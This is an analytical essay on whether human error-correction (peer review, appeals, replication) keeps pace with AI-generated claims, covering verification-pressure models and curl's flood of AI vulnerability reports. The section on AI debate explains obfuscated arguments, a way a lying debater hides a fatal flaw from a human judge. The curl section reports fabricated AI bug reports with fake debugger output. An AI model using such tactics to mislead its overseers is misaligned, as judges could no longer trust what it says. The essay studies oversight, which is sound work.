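# Whether slow human error-correction survives fast, numerous and cheaply copied AI arguers

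## What peer review, appeals and replication assume about the people arguing

Scientific journals, courts and research fields each have a procedure for catching mistaken claims. In peer review, outside experts read a manuscript before a journal publishes it. In an appeal, a higher court reviews a decision that the losing side disputes. In replication, other researchers repeat a study to see whether they get the same result. These procedures developed among people, who can produce arguments only as fast as they can think and write. AI systems now produce papers, legal filings and letters to the editor far faster, and whether the procedures still work at that speed is an open question. An *arguer* is a person or AI system that submits a claim with supporting reasons and gains from its acceptance, and a *checker* is one that decides whether the claim holds up.

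### How the three remedies work

Peer review comes early in the life of a scientific claim. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors describes the usual arrangement in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*. An editor picks reviewers, mostly from outside the journal's staff, who read the manuscript in confidence and send back criticism. The editor then decides whether to publish, and need not follow the reviewers' advice or even consult any reviewers. If a reviewer finds a mistake, the editor may give the authors a chance to fix it or may reject the paper, even after accepting it. Reviewers mostly judge what the authors report and seldom rerun anything. The committee calls the value of peer review "widely debated".

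The same guidance plans for errors that reviewers miss. Journals should give readers a way to criticise published articles, authors should respond, and investigators should keep their data for at least ten years. If a published paper turns out to be unreliable, the journal can retract (publicly withdraw) it. Journals have already had to deal with mass-produced papers. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals, recently rewrote its 2019 retraction guidelines. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, gave the main reason in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*: "systematic problems with the peer review process, such as paper mills". Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated papers, and publishers have sometimes had to retract hundreds or thousands of papers at once.

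An appeals court reviews a case only when a party asks it to. The losing party in a US federal trial normally has a right to appeal, according to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*. Court staff randomly assign three judges, who read written briefs and often hear oral argument, usually about fifteen minutes a side. The appellant has to persuade them that the lower court made what U.S. Courts calls a substantial error, and cannot introduce new evidence or testimony, according to the Ninth Circuit's *The Appeal Process*. The American Bar Association explains that the higher court can reverse a verdict for harmful errors but lets it stand if the errors were harmless.

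Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave an economic case for this design. Litigants know things about where the court went wrong, and letting the loser decide whether to appeal uses that knowledge. It also saves resources, because the higher court hears only some of the cases. Shavell (2010) notes, however, that a reversal may be valuable to society as new law but of no interest to the appellant, so private and public reasons for appealing can diverge. The sorting of cases also depends on appeals taking money or effort. If they took neither, losers with no real complaint would appeal too, and the higher court would learn little from the fact that a case had reached it.

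Replication has no presiding officer and no deadline. A second team decides, perhaps years later, that a published result matters enough to repeat, then collects new data and compares the findings. If they differ, researchers argue about which study went wrong. A correction or retraction may follow, or the field may stop relying on the published result. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) counts a faithful replication among the relatively decisive checks, along with proofs and falsifiable experiments. But it also notes that checking a major mathematical proof can take experts months, and that a noisy study can be expensive and settle little.

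Peer review, appeals and replication all tolerate early mistakes. If a reviewer misses a flaw, readers and replicators may still catch it, and if a trial judge errs, an appeal panel may correct the error. This is sensible, because giving every claim the most thorough check would bring publishing and the courts to a halt. But the later checks catch only some of the errors, and they move only as fast as people can work. The arrangement works as long as the first check lets through no more errors than the later ones can handle, and people don't build too much on a wrong result in the meantime.

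### AI debate

People who train AI systems have a checking problem of their own. Training rewards a system for good answers, and once the system knows more than the person scoring it, that person may be unable to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to set a second AI system to finding the faults. Their game has five rules:

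1. Both AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, possibly the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The three researchers treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. If it does, training by debate should reward honesty, and the trained system can then answer questions without a debate each time.

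A debate can stay short because it follows only the disputed point. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives a small example. The liar says that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says eight. The liar has to put the extra prime somewhere, so he claims that there are five primes up to 10 and, when pressed again, that two of them are between 5 and 10. The judge then has to check only a few numbers to see that 7 is the only prime among them. Each challenge roughly halves the range in dispute, so a dispute over a million steps takes about twenty rounds, provided that the honest debater knows each time which half contains the error.

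Irving and colleagues found some early support for the idea. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater, each committed in advance to a label, took turns choosing the pixels, the right label won 88.9% of the time. They also proved that, under perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs. Without a debate, the judge can check answers only to problems in NP, the class whose answers come with a short, checkable proof. However, the theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, an assumption that turned out to matter.

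### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried the debate game on people in 2019. Debaters who understood physics argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one before non-expert judges. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

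Free-form debate did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on it. Liars dodged questions and shifted the meanings of words. For example, they used "the iceberg" to include or exclude its air bubble, depending on which helped their argument. So the team wrote stricter rules that required debaters to settle on one disputed sub-claim and argue only about that. Debaters could also cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent, which didn't know what had happened since in the debate. Human debaters could only approximate this by having a teammate stand in for the copy.

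One difficulty remained. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, and used Bernoulli's principle to argue for the wrong answer. The two pipes had to squirt equally far, or one could build a perpetual motion machine, so in the honest role Barnes was fairly sure the argument failed but could not say which step was wrong.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described this as a general weakness. An *obfuscated argument* is an argument with a fatal flaw that neither its author nor an honest opponent can feasibly locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factors by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can quickly test that factors exist, so at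 least one of the two claims must be false, but reliably identifying which one would amount to factoring the number.

Suppose the liar divides the candidate factors of RSA-2048, up to its square root, into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no prime factor. Exactly one of the number's two prime factors is below the square root, so 999,999 of these claims are true and one is false. A judge who could check a range perfectly, but had time for only a hundred, would have a one in ten thousand chance of finding the false claim.

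Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard and that the proof behind the quick test is comparatively easy to check. They worry instead about a method that works on ordinary subjects. The liar picks a sub-claim that an honest debater might plausibly make, and that has about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer is wrong. The liar asserts both the sub-claim and that the answer follows from it, then defends each assertion in the same way. In a version with formal logic, the number of steps doubles at every stage, but exactly one step is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and any one of them has a better than 99.9% chance of being true.

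Sound arguments can look much like flawed ones. When the two researchers wrote out honest arguments for their physics answers, two of the arguments reached about 30 steps each with less than half written out, and an error in any of many steps could have invalidated the whole argument. Whether or not the argument is sound, the judge sees a long argument that one side says is probably free of flaws and the other says probably isn't. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if it is small enough for somebody to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many.

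There is little experimental evidence for this. Barnes told the podcast host Filan in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can build such arguments at will. The researchers had made some, examined them and judged that a practised debater could make more. Some of the mechanics arguments seemed wrong to Barnes, who had no such instinct for quantum physics and so was roughly in the position of a judge outside their field. Researchers have since designed debate rules to address the problem, including the prover-estimator debate of 2025.

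Humans write such arguments too, sometimes by accident. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that passed as correct for years. But a person needs a long time to write a lengthy, convincing wrong proof, so will not write many.

### What used to limit the supply

Peer review, appeals and replication assume that making a plausible argument takes about as much time as checking it. This used to be roughly true. A paper that took a year to write might take a reviewer a day to assess and another laboratory a year to replicate, but anyone who wanted to use up many weeks of a checker's time had to spend many weeks of their own.

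Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), likewise argue that the difficulty of writing and thinking limited how much text many institutions received, and that recipients cannot keep up without that limit. Their opening case is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because it received so many AI-generated stories. Many submitters had apparently just pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot. In science, You and colleagues observe that AI makes paper-like text easier to produce while reviewers' time does not grow in proportion. They call the resulting load on checkers "verification pressure".

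AI changes four things about arguers, and each strains the remedies in a different place.

Speed causes the most trouble for replication, because a field that works with AI can build several further results on a wrong one before anyone has finished repeating it. The number of arguers is mainly a problem for peer review, because reviewers have limited hours and manuscripts must either wait longer or get less attention. Low cost removes the sorting that Shavell saw in appeals, because a litigant who can generate a brief for almost nothing has little reason to ask first whether the court really erred.

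Exact copying is the least familiar of the four. Human arguers differ from one another, and checkers implicitly rely on this when they treat agreement between separate people as evidence. A thousand letters to a legislator, or five analyses that confirm a finding, may now come from one AI system and share the same blind spot. A second reviewer or an appeal panel adds less if it depends on the same system as whoever made the first judgment.

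Copying can also help the checker. Barnes et al. wanted a rule that let saved copies be cross-examined, which is easy with software and impossible with people. Barnes told Filan that the team had most reason to be pleased with this rule. The Schneier on Security essay mentions other uses of AI in checking, by peer reviewers to evaluate papers and by courts to sort their caseload. You et al. would rather have AI carry out checks, such as whether a paper's code matches its text, than imitate human reviewers' scores.

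Many of the new arguments are also correct, or come from people who previously had no good way to make them. AI gives researchers who write in a second language the editing help that richer colleagues could always buy, and it helps citizens without a speechwriter put their case to a legislator. Sound arguments also take time to check. An institution that stops accepting submissions, as *Clarkesworld* did for a while, turns away good work too.

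## Measuring whether checking keeps up with arguing

An editor considering closing submissions, as *Clarkesworld* did, first needs to know how far behind the checkers are. You, Cao and Gurevych define verification pressure using three numbers that most venues can at least estimate. The *claim rate*, R, is the number of claims that arrive for checking in a given period, such as a week. The *effective cost*, C, is the number of hours it takes to settle one claim. *Checking capacity*, B, is the number of checking hours available in the same period. *Verification pressure* is RC/B, the hours of checking needed divided by the hours available.

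At a pressure of 1 or less, the checkers can in principle get to everything. Above 1 they cannot, and the *checked share*, q, which is the fraction of claims that get a decisive check, falls below 1:

q = min(1, B/(RC))

C is more than the effort of a single check, because some checks settle nothing. You and colleagues therefore divide the effort of a check by the chance that it is decisive. Suppose a reviewer can read a paper in an hour, but reading shows whether the main result holds only one time in ten. A decisive answer then takes ten hours on average. If rerunning the code takes four hours and settles the matter eight times in ten, a decisive answer takes five. This calculation can underestimate the time reading takes, because it assumes that each attempt is independent, and a second reader may get stuck in the same place as the first. Reading alone can be quite indecisive. *Can We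 Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two independent panels disagreed about roughly a quarter of the submissions.

### A worked example

Suppose a venue has 100 checker hours a week and each claim takes 2 hours to settle. It can settle 50 claims a week, so 50 arrivals give a pressure of 1. If 200 claims arrive, they need 400 hours of checking, so the pressure is 4 and the checked share is 0.25.

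If the venue drops nothing, the other 150 claims wait, and another 150 join them every week. *AI Space Physics* (2026) calculates next week's backlog as this week's backlog plus arrivals minus capacity, with a minimum of zero. After ten weeks, 1,500 claims are waiting, which is thirty weeks' work. If arrivals then return to 50 a week, the checkers can only keep up with new claims, and the backlog stays at 1,500. At 40 a week, the venue needs 150 weeks to clear it. People often use claims unchecked instead of dropping them or waiting, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the falling cost of automation encourages this.

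Even a pressure of 1 is too high in practice, because claims don't arrive evenly. Checkers can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for the extra claims of a busy one, so those claims stay in the queue. In the simplest textbook queue, with one checker and random arrivals, the average wait before a check begins is four times the length of an average check at a pressure of 0.8, nine times at 0.9 and nineteen times at 0.95. According to *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), major publishers report that submissions are growing by around 20% a year or more. At that rate, with fixed capacity, pressure doubles in under four years.

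### What to count

The claim rate includes claims resubmitted after rejection. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated a research community that had 193 submissions in its tenth year when its population did not grow and authors did not resubmit rejected papers. Population growth alone raised this to 364, resubmission alone to 489, and the two together to 867, of which 61% were resubmissions. Population growth alone hardly changed the number of reviews per active reviewer, presumably because the newcomers reviewed papers as well as writing them, which AI systems that only submit would not do.

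The time needed to check each claim is harder to estimate, and the length of the text is a poor guide. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a brief AI answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. The estimate should also include the time spent on repairs. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a queue of tasks in which people review AI drafts. In that model, AI can stabilize an overloaded queue only if reviewing the drafts and redoing work in which errors were missed takes less human time than doing the tasks by hand.

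Capacity is the easiest of the three to overstate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that wanted its developers to double their output. Pull requests, which are code changes normally reviewed by a colleague, rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company kept pace by routing work around human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approvals without comments roughly doubled. Counting approvals would have shown no problem, even though the share of changes reviewed with comments fell sharply. The silent approvals and automated review may still have been good enough, because the share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly.

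*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) directly measured something close to the checked share in 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. It counted a change as reviewed if somebody other than its author had formally reviewed it. The reviewed share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% for contributors with strong signs of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI.

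Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for outstanding checks on claims that later work already relies on. An unchecked speculative idea does little harm while everyone treats it as speculative, but it adds to the debt once somebody designs an experiment around it. Backlogs of the same size can therefore do very different amounts of harm, so a venue should count how many of its waiting claims other people are already using. Celik and Al-Hashimi concede that no field ever clears the whole debt, and recommend checking the claims on which the next important decision depends.

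### How closely scores follow the truth

Suppose a quarter of the claims get a decisive check and checkers judge the rest by appearances. To work out how good the resulting scores are, You and colleagues let T stand for a claim's true quality and S for its score. A decisive check reveals T. Without one, the checker goes by visible features such as benchmark results, and is off by an error Δ, which averages zero and is unrelated to T. The noise ratio r is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of T. They then write the score as

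S = T + (1 − q)Δ

The covariance of S and T is just the variance of T, because the error is unrelated to the truth. The variance of S is Var(T) + (1 − q)²Var(Δ). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between score and truth:

(1 + (1 − q)² r)^(−1/2)

This is correct algebra for a process other than the one in their text. The text describes a lottery in which some claims get a decisive check and the others get a judgment on appearances. The equation instead gives every claim the same blend of the two. In a lottery, S equals T with probability q and T + Δ with probability 1 − q. The full error then falls on a fraction 1 − q of the claims and adds (1 − q)Var(Δ) to the variance of the scores, without the square. The correlation becomes

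(1 + (1 − q) r)^(−1/2)

For the venue with 100 checker hours, and a noise ratio of 1, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Claims per week | Pressure | Checked share | Weekly backlog growth if nothing is dropped | Correlation, blend | Correlation, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.25 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.1 | 450 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

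The gap between the two formulas looks small here but can be large when noise is high and most claims are checked. With a noise ratio of 10 and nine claims in ten checked, the blend gives a correlation of 0.95 and the lottery gives 0.71. The choice of formula also affects how many hours of checking are needed. For the venue with 200 claims a week to reach a correlation of 0.9 at a noise ratio of 1, the published blend formula requires checking 52% of claims, or about 206 hours a week, while the lottery formula requires 77%, or about 306 hours.

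The blend would be right if reviewers checked a quarter of every paper and that removed a quarter of the error. This may be roughly true of a paper with many separate results, but not of a long proof with one false step, where a reviewer can verify a quarter of the steps and learn almost nothing about whether the proof is correct.

If the venue publishes which claims it checked, readers can rely on those claims' scores and give the others less weight. In the 200-claim case, this raises the best attainable correlation from 0.76 to 0.79 without adding checking hours.

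To estimate r, You and colleagues suggest audits in which a venue reruns a sample of experiments under controlled conditions and compares the reported gains with the audited ones. The variance of the difference approximates the noise, and the variance of the audited gains approximates the true variation. They expect r to rise as a field matures, because real improvements shrink while the noise does not. Both formulas also assume that errors are unrelated to quality. If arguers polish their weakest claims the most, the scores will follow the truth less closely than either formula predicts.

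### When authors stop investing in truth

So far the quality of the claims has been fixed, but authors respond to how they are judged. You and colleagues let an author divide one unit of effort between making a claim true and making it look good. If e is the part that goes into truth, the author's payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

Here f is the reward for truth, which rises with effort e at a diminishing rate, and γ is the reward for a unit of polish when nobody checks. Shifting a little effort from polish to truth adds f′(e), the slope of f, per unit of effort and loses (1 − q)γ. The author chooses the e at which the two are equal. But if f′(0) ≤ (1 − q)γ, even the first bit of effort on truth adds no more than polish would, and the author puts all effort into polish.

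This example uses f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 3, chosen only for easy arithmetic. At a pressure of 1, authors put all their effort into truth. At 1.5 they put in half, at 2 a quarter, and at 3 or above none, so authors at the venue with a pressure of 4 put no effort into truth. If γ were below 2, authors would always put some effort into truth, even with no checks.

The theorem assumes that authors receive the full reward for truth whether or not anyone checks. This fits a scientist who cares about being right or expects rivals to build on the result, but not a paper mill, which benefits from truth only when somebody checks. If the reward is q·f(e) instead, effort in the same example stops at a pressure of about 1.7. A penalty for authors whose claims fail a check would encourage effort, which is one reason You and colleagues want venues to audit a random sample of accepted papers.

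A venue's reputation can stay high after its authors have changed their behaviour. The correlation between score and truth depends on r, which reflects papers already written, perhaps by authors who formed their habits when checks were common. The incentive to give up on truth depends on q and γ, and changes as soon as checks become less frequent. Suppose the venue with a pressure of 4 starts with careful authors and a noise ratio of 0.1. The lottery formula gives a correlation of 0.96, so decisions look excellent, although new authors already have no reason to aim for truth. If r later rises to 5, the correlation drops to 0.46. An editor who monitors only the quality of past decisions will therefore notice the problem late, and should monitor pressure as well.

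*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) gives another reason to expect a delay. In its model, readers with limited attention ignore authors of low reputation, trust those of high reputation and check only those in between. As writing gets easier, this middle group shrinks from both ends. If readers gain 1 from a correct result and lose 2 from a wrong one, they end up trusting every author whose papers are right at least two-thirds of the time and ignoring everyone else, with almost no checking. An author who earned a reputation before writing became so easy could then let standards slip, and few readers would check. As support, Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel laureate author, 48% when it was anonymous and 65% when it listed only the junior co-author.

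According to Kuhle, the trend would reverse, with readers checking a wider range of authors, only if the attention needed for each check fell proportionally faster than the cost of writing. This assumes that readers' total attention is fixed.

### What the model leaves out

You and colleagues assume that checkers draw claims at random from a stream and have a fixed number of hours to check them. Real venues sort claims first, and what a venue does affects both the stream of claims and the hours available for checking.

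Bergstrom and Gross (2026) argue in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* that submissions rise when review gets worse. Authors in their model submit to an elite journal when their chance of acceptance is high enough, which means above 20% if publication is worth five times the cost of submitting. Noisy review gives weak papers a better chance, so more authors submit. Editors then have to overwork their good reviewers or recruit worse ones, which makes review noisier still. Bergstrom and Gross also argue, though they don't model this formally, that the load falls back only slowly after a one-time surge. A pressure of 4 measured today may therefore understate next year's pressure, even if AI gets no cheaper.

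The hours that reviewers give can shrink as well. In *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), also a theoretical model, AI tools bring in more reviewers but lower their average effort, so a head count overstates capacity. Achim assumes that volunteers give time in proportion to the knowledge that an hour of review establishes. The editor in this model separates stronger from weaker researchers as well as anyone could, by demanding ambitious projects in return for certain kinds of review, since weaker researchers find ambition harder to fake. As AI makes ambitious projects easier to produce, the editor has to demand even broader ones to tell the two groups apart, and these take longer to check. Past some level of technology, both verified knowledge and reviewers' time stop growing and may fall. This happens because the editor can't observe quality directly; an editor who could would never be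 worse off when research became easier.

Sorting can still help a good deal. Lei You's *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) extends the analysis to venues that screen many claims with little effort before fully checking a few. Suppose that one claim in ten is worth a full check, that the venue screens 200 and checks 50, and that the screen supplies a hundredth of a bit of information about which ones are worthwhile. Random checking finds a worthwhile claim 10% of the time. Screening can raise that to at most about 22%, according to the paper's theorem. The possible improvement grows with the square root of the number of claims screened per check, so doubling it requires screening four times as many claims per check. Returns can diminish faster if the screen rarely gives a claim an exceptionally high score. The analysis also assumes that nobody tailors claims to pass the screen, although arguers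 who gain from acceptance have a strong incentive to do so.

The share of claims checked also doesn't show what happens to the rest. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, considers a journal that can review only one paper in four. It can reject the others unread, or approve those that pass a weaker test, which lets through three-quarters of the good papers and a fifth of the bad ones. Readers see the same stamp of approval either way. Rejection always leaves a higher proportion of good papers among those approved, but it also puts good papers among the unapproved, which narrows the difference between the two groups. If 20% of papers are good, the gap between an approved and an unapproved paper's chance of being good is 0.84 with rejection and 0.52 with the weaker test. If 60% are good, the figures are 0.47 and 0.64. The two policies produce equal gaps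 when 41% are good, so a journal needs a rough estimate of the share of good submissions before it can choose between them.

### Why each check costs so much

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that filtering works only while the effort of checking a paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what the community can do. This is nearly the same condition that You and colleagues reach, but Ma reaches it by considering the effort involved. Like Schneier and Sanders, Ma holds that the effort of writing used to keep the number of papers down.

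Ma argues that better AI may not by itself bring writing and checking back into balance, because paper mills can keep using worse systems as long as plausible text earns rewards. Ma also argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, which even a better checker must go through one at a time. This second argument is weaker, since software can check many papers in parallel. But those checks also need to be decisive, and Ma cites tests in which automated checkers missed many serious errors.

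Ma's remedy is meant to lower C. Every reader who wants to verify a paper has to work out from the prose which evidence supports which claim and what the authors assumed. In a "blueprint", the author records this once, as a diagram that links claims to evidence, assumptions and definitions, so reviewers can examine one part without reconstructing the whole. If a blueprint takes an author ten hours and saves each reader one, ten readers save as much time as the author spent. For the venue with 200 claims a week, halving the time per check would cut the pressure from 4 to 2. Getting back to 1 would require cutting the time per check from two hours to thirty minutes.

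Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether it saves reviewers time. The extra work for authors may not deter many weak submissions, because Ma expects AI agents to do much of it and admits that a dishonest author can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose. If so, claims could keep arriving at the same rate, and any gain would have to come from checking them faster.

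## Telling a flood of false claims from a flood of true ones

True claims add to verification pressure just as false ones do. A venue can find out which kind it is getting by tracking the *confirmed rate*, the share of submitted claims that prove true under a full check.

The curl project received a flood of false claims and a flood of true ones within about a year. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, a bug that an attacker could exploit, and a small team of maintainers decides whether it is real. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, has published figures throughout.

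### When most reports were wrong

In April 2019 curl began a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg (2024) counted 477 reports up to October 2024. The team had confirmed 73 of them, or about 15%, and the average reward was $1,220.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the work each report requires. The curl team then had seven members, and one of them usually replied within an hour. Several members would examine the claim, run any code that came with it and question the reporter, which took from a few hours to several days. If they confirmed the claim, they also had to agree on its severity, write a patch and publish an advisory.

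Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025 about a fifth of the year's reports to curl were AI "slop" and only about 5% were genuine. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a bogus report that Stenberg spent far too long on. It described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included a proof of concept and debugger output. But the function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake.

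The team asked reporters to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. According to Stenberg's weekly newsletter, the team received twelve reports in one week of December through HackerOne, the platform that handled the bounty, and confirmed none of them.

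curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg put the program's total at 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The confirmed rate had fallen below 5% in 2025.

### When the reports got better

The project also moved its reporting to GitHub, where it keeps its code, but found GitHub's tools unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. Reports then arrived at about double the 2025 rate. This time the team confirmed 15 to 16% of them, and almost all showed signs of AI, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*. By May the team was receiving more than one a day. It once received 18 within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier.

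| Period | Reports a month | Confirmed rate | Reports checked per confirmed flaw | Confirmed flaws a month | Other reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 7 | 15% | 6.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2025 | 15 | under 5% | over 20 | under 1 | over 14 |
| Spring 2026 | 30 | 15–16% | 6–7 | 5 | 25 |

The monthly figures for 2025 and 2026 are rough estimates based on Stenberg's statement in *The pressure* (2026) that reports were coming more than once a day, twice as fast as in 2025.

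The team now had to read no more reports per real flaw than in the early years, but its total load was twice that of 2025 and more than four times that of the early years. If every assessment took four hours, the monthly total would have risen from 28 hours in the early years to 60 in 2025 and then to 120. The team also received more reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities than it had in 2025.

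This estimate probably understates the increase, because better reports take longer to assess, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The slides also cite an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each finding would have cost about $128,000.

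In June Stenberg apologised to curl's mailing list for leaving code changes unmerged because security reports had taken up the time. An editor who looked only at the share of reports that were confirmed would have concluded that the crisis was over.

The confirmed rate also does not count rejected reports that were partly right. In 2026 about 43% of reports described a real bug that was not a vulnerability. Including the confirmed reports, well over half had found something wrong in the code. AI tools are poor at judging whether a bug endangers anyone, though Stenberg notes that human reporters are too. A venue that receives such claims should therefore record separately how often the finding is real and how often it is as important as the arguer says.

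### What happened after the summer break

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive at once when submissions reopened on August 3.

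In mid-August Stenberg's newsletter described the rate of reports as rather low, and on August 24 Stenberg wrote that security scanners from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. The next day Stenberg counted 29 reports from the security company Aisle. This comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), which is Aisle's own publicity, but Stenberg's newsletter of September 5 also attributes most of a long queue to Aisle. The low rate in August had not meant that curl was free of flaws, and one more AI system was enough to fill the queue again.

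In September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first vulnerability since 2023 that the curl team rated high severity. The October release fixed it and 23 other vulnerabilities. People often advise Stenberg to ignore AI-generated reports, but he answers in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg 2026) that this would leave curl's users exposed to real vulnerabilities. The team would have missed the September flaw, for example.

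For several days in a row in the second half of October, the curl team received about ten new vulnerability reports a day. The team decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public from October 26, so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects this to spread the work among more people, but not to reduce the work that each report takes. The team could not simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities has an appeals process through which somebody else could have had them listed anyway.

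In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, after signing up for regular scans by Anthropic. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The team read nine reports for each confirmed vulnerability, yet 41 of the 45 described a real problem. The 11% is not quite comparable with the spring's rate of 15 to 16%, because the team had since become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability.

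By mid-November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year from all sources, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. But in one week that month it received eight reports and confirmed none of them. On December 5, another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner were on hold until after the next release.

A flood of true claims should eventually shrink because each fix leaves one fewer flaw to find, whereas people can invent false claims forever. Stenberg has said that true reports about curl might plateau within a few years. But the AI tools also try an almost infinite number of strange option combinations that users are unlikely to need, so the important flaws may run out long before the trivial ones do.

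### Why the quality recovered

The money, the platform and the AI tools all changed within a few months, so curl's record alone cannot cleanly separate their effects.

Stenberg suspected that money had attracted the false reports, but a bounty was not enough to cause a flood. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to comparable open-source programs that also paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the four quarters in which curl's rose sharply. A bounty may not have been necessary either, since an audience member at Stenberg's February talk said that reports to a project without one had risen by 600%.

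Ending the payments may still have discouraged people from inventing flaws in the hope of a reward. But that effect alone would have raised the share of reports that were confirmed without much changing the number of confirmed flaws, which rose several times over.

False reports stayed rare after curl returned to HackerOne in March, so rare that a single one in August made the newsletter. This suggests that HackerOne had not been attracting them. The change of platform could still explain why far fewer reports arrived in February. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg wondered whether the senders of slop had not found the new address yet, although some slop had already reached GitHub.

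Better AI tools were the main reason reports improved. Reports from skilled users, at least, were improving before the bounty ended. 2025 was a bad year for public reports, but that October the team finished going through 809 possible issues from the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle, and about 15% led to fixes. In December, all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools. By the following spring, ordinary reporters were sending in work of similar quality, often with a script that triggered the problem, something that used to be hard to write.

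In April 2026, maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they too were receiving more and better reports. Stenberg calls this poll unscientific, and it probably attracted maintainers who had something to complain about. But Ruby was on the list, although its bounty program had seen no rise in the previous year, and curl's decision to stop paying for reports cannot explain the change at Ruby. Most likely, better tools increased both the number and the quality of reports, while the end of curl's bounty helped to keep invented ones away.

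### Code that software can test first

People also propose changes to curl's code, and software checks these first. About 200 automatic jobs build and test each change, and the maintainers don't need to look at it until every job passes. In January Stenberg gave this as the reason bad code contributions had not been a problem for curl. A machine-checked proof allows the same kind of automatic test in mathematics. For a vulnerability report, a script can show that curl misbehaves, but somebody still has to judge whether that puts users at risk.

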